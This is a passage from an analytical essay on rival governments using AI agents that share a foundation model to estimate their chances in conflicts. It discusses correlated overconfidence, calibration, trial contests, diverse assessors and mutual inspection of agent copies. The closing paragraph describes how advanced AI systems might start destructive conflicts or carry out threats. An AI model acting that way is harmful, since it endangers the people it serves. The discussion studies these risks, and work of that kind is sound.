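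Agents seem unlikely to reason this way unprompted. In the debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran, copies stayed overconfident even when they knew they were evenly matched or saw each other's bets. Telling them explicitly that the odds were even largely removed the error, but their average bet still rose by 6 points in the rebuttal round, after they had read each other's opening speeches, and by another point at the end.

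A government would therefore do better to build the calculation into the ordinary software around the agent than to tell the agent it faces a copy and rely on it to draw the right conclusion. The software could run the model for both sides, average the results and give the agent the average. It might have to repeat this figure at each stage, since the models drifted away from it during a debate.

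### What a rival's readiness to fight reveals

B's readiness to fight is evidence that B's private files look good to B. The naive players in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* overvalue war because they treat the odds and the prize as unrelated. Their mistake is a case of what economists call cursedness. Cursed players correctly predict how often others take each action but learn nothing from those actions about what the others know.

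The paper also covers players who only partly account for the connection between odds and prize. Their overvaluation is proportional to the part they ignore. In the earlier example of rich and poor players, a rich player would prefer war to keeping what it has only if it ignored more than 85% of the connection, so a modest improvement in reasoning could be enough to prevent war. The proof is about hypothetical players and doesn't establish how strongly language models share their failing.

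A shared model may help an agent interpret its rival's behaviour. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and B's agent would recommend standing firm 80% of the time when B is strong and 20% when B is weak. A firm stand then raises the chance that B is strong to 80%. If the agent tends to overrate its own side, it might recommend standing firm 95% of the time when B is strong and 65% when B is weak, and a firm stand would raise the chance only to about 59%. A could estimate these rates by running its own copies of the model on invented files for a strong B and a weak B.

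If A attributes B's firmness to overconfidence but doesn't correct its own agent for the same bias, it has a sophisticated reason to ignore the evidence and ends up where the naive player started.

### Scoring past estimates

A government can compare agents' past estimates with what happened to measure an error that the agents can't detect themselves. If an agent gave its own side an average 62% chance of winning over many contests and its side won half of them, the government can subtract 12 percentage points from the next estimate. It can do this without knowing what caused the error, even if the rival's agent makes the same one.

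In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe correcting a model's probabilities afterwards, using past outcomes and crowd forecasts. This can work better than training the model itself to forecast. For developers who do train the model, they recommend proper scores, which are scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. Rewarding a model only for being right doesn't discourage overconfidence. But they also warn that training on single outcomes can reward luck and teach a model to find reasons for whatever happened.

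The main obstacle for rivals is the number of outcomes they would need. When contests are about even, measuring an average error to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 settled contests, because each yes-or-no result gives so little information. No country has fought that many comparable wars. Price wars, lawsuits and attempted cyberattacks are more common, but a correction learned from them may not apply to armies. Rivals would also have to start collecting outcomes again whenever the developer replaces the model.

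It is safer for an agent to correct an error in its own favour than one that both agents make in the same direction. If both agents err in A's favour and only B corrects the error, a settlement can become harder to reach. But if B stops overrating itself, the average gap always shrinks, whatever A does. B will then accept less than it would have demanded, though still no less than it expects from fighting.

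### Trial contests

Rivals could create the missing outcomes by holding trial contests, such as war games or cyber exercises, whose results both can see. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.64 and B puts A's chance at 0.36. They can't settle because this gap of 0.28 exceeds their combined costs of 0.20. Each gives its own estimate the weight of 20 past contests. If they hold 20 trials and A wins ten, A's estimate should fall to (0.64 × 20 + 10)/40 = 0.57 and B's should rise to 0.43. The gap is then 0.14, which is less than their combined costs, so a deal is possible.

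This works only if the agents give the results their proper weight. Xu and colleagues report that models update too cautiously and inconsistently when they see evidence from after their training. The debates are the closest thing to a trial contest between copies, and the models' confidence rose during them. But nobody announced a winner after each round, so the same exchange could look favorable to both models. A trial needs a clear score, preferably one the agents don't produce themselves.

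A side with a secret weapon would leave it out of the trial, and a side that wanted its rival to be careless might lose on purpose. If the organisers built the simulation from the assumptions about tanks or missiles of the model the agents share, its results would repeat the agents' mistake and seem to confirm it.

### Assessors with different errors

Finding a mistake that both agents make requires an assessor that doesn't make it. Hossain and colleagues found that such an assessor may be a weaker model. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as three Gemini models had with each other. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

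More independence didn't always improve decisions. On the same set of questions, a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set, where the leading models were less accurate, all eleven did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A weaker assessor may therefore be more useful as a warning than as a vote. When it disagrees with both rivals' agents, an analyst has a reason to look again, although the weaker assessor will often be wrong.

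Software can also look for models that make the same errors. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes detecting groups of related agents from their patterns of agreement, without knowing any correct answers, and giving their votes less weight. This method suits a government with many agents and many questions. It can't find a pattern in two agents' agreement on a single question, and if every available model makes the same mistake, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

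Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with trusted answers to estimate how accurate the models are and which mistakes they share, and then choosing how to combine their votes. When they applied such a selection method to eight other datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time, so the trusted questions served as a safeguard but did not improve the results. For rivals, the hard part would be writing questions about military strength whose answers both sides trust.

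### Talking it over

Discussion helps human forecasters, so it seems a natural remedy for agents too. The survey by Xu and colleagues reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of the same model. That finding comes from *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), which tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament.

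Three agents forecast each question separately, then each read all three forecasts with their reasons and revised its own. Some groups had one agent from each company, and others had three instances of one model. In some groups every agent had the same background information, and in others each had a different piece. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, a penalty that grows steeply when a forecaster is confident and wrong.

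| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | Chance of so large a change by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 1.7% |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 18% |
| One model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 14% |
| One model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 72% |

Schneider and Schramm suggest that instances of one model have correlated errors, so reading each other's forecasts adds no outside view. Xu and colleagues point out that the study didn't measure whether the errors differed. The gain of about 4% is also fragile. Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would have missed the threshold under the usual adjustment for running four tests, which the researchers didn't make.

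The study provides little evidence on whether agents can pool private information, which rivals would have the most to gain from. The background information didn't improve the forecasts even before the discussion, so the agents had nothing useful to pool. The agents also shared the goal of accuracy, while rivals' agents would have reasons to mislead each other. If the result holds, two rivals using the same model shouldn't expect a discussion to expose its mistakes. They might do better to add a third participant that uses a different model.

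### Letting copies inspect each other

Better reasoning can't remove disagreement that comes from private information, and rivals keep that information private because revealing it is dangerous. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a way for advanced AI systems to limit what they reveal. Each side makes a copy of its agent, the copies inspect one another, and they send back only the private information needed to reach a bargain.

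In one of Clifton's examples, a country's private information includes its real strength and the details of a secret technology. It reveals both on condition that the other side commits not to use the details to harm it. The two then settle by a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning as in a war. If country A's chance is 0.60, the prize is worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B on average, compared with 50 and 30 from a war.

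Sometimes a conditional promise isn't necessary. If both sides can prove their strength, a strong side gains by doing so, and then the next strongest does too, until staying silent suggests weakness. This fails when a side can't prove its strength without exposing a vulnerability. For those cases, Clifton cites a 2022 result with Anthony DiGiovanni that agents able to disclose and commit conditionally always have a way to avoid wasteful conflict that neither would gain by abandoning.

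Sharing a foundation model might make inspection easier, because each side would already know the model the other's agent started from and could focus on what later training changed. But it wouldn't make the result more accurate, because copies that pooled all their files would probably agree closely on an estimate that still contained their shared error.

Clifton gives several reasons why advanced systems might fight anyway. Building agents that others can inspect may take time that a side in a race doesn't want to lose. Systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine one another. A very complex agent's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise without simulations that need a lot of computing power, and the other side may be unable to verify that the files are real. Partial progress could make things worse, since an actor whose commitments are more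 believable may carry out threats more often.
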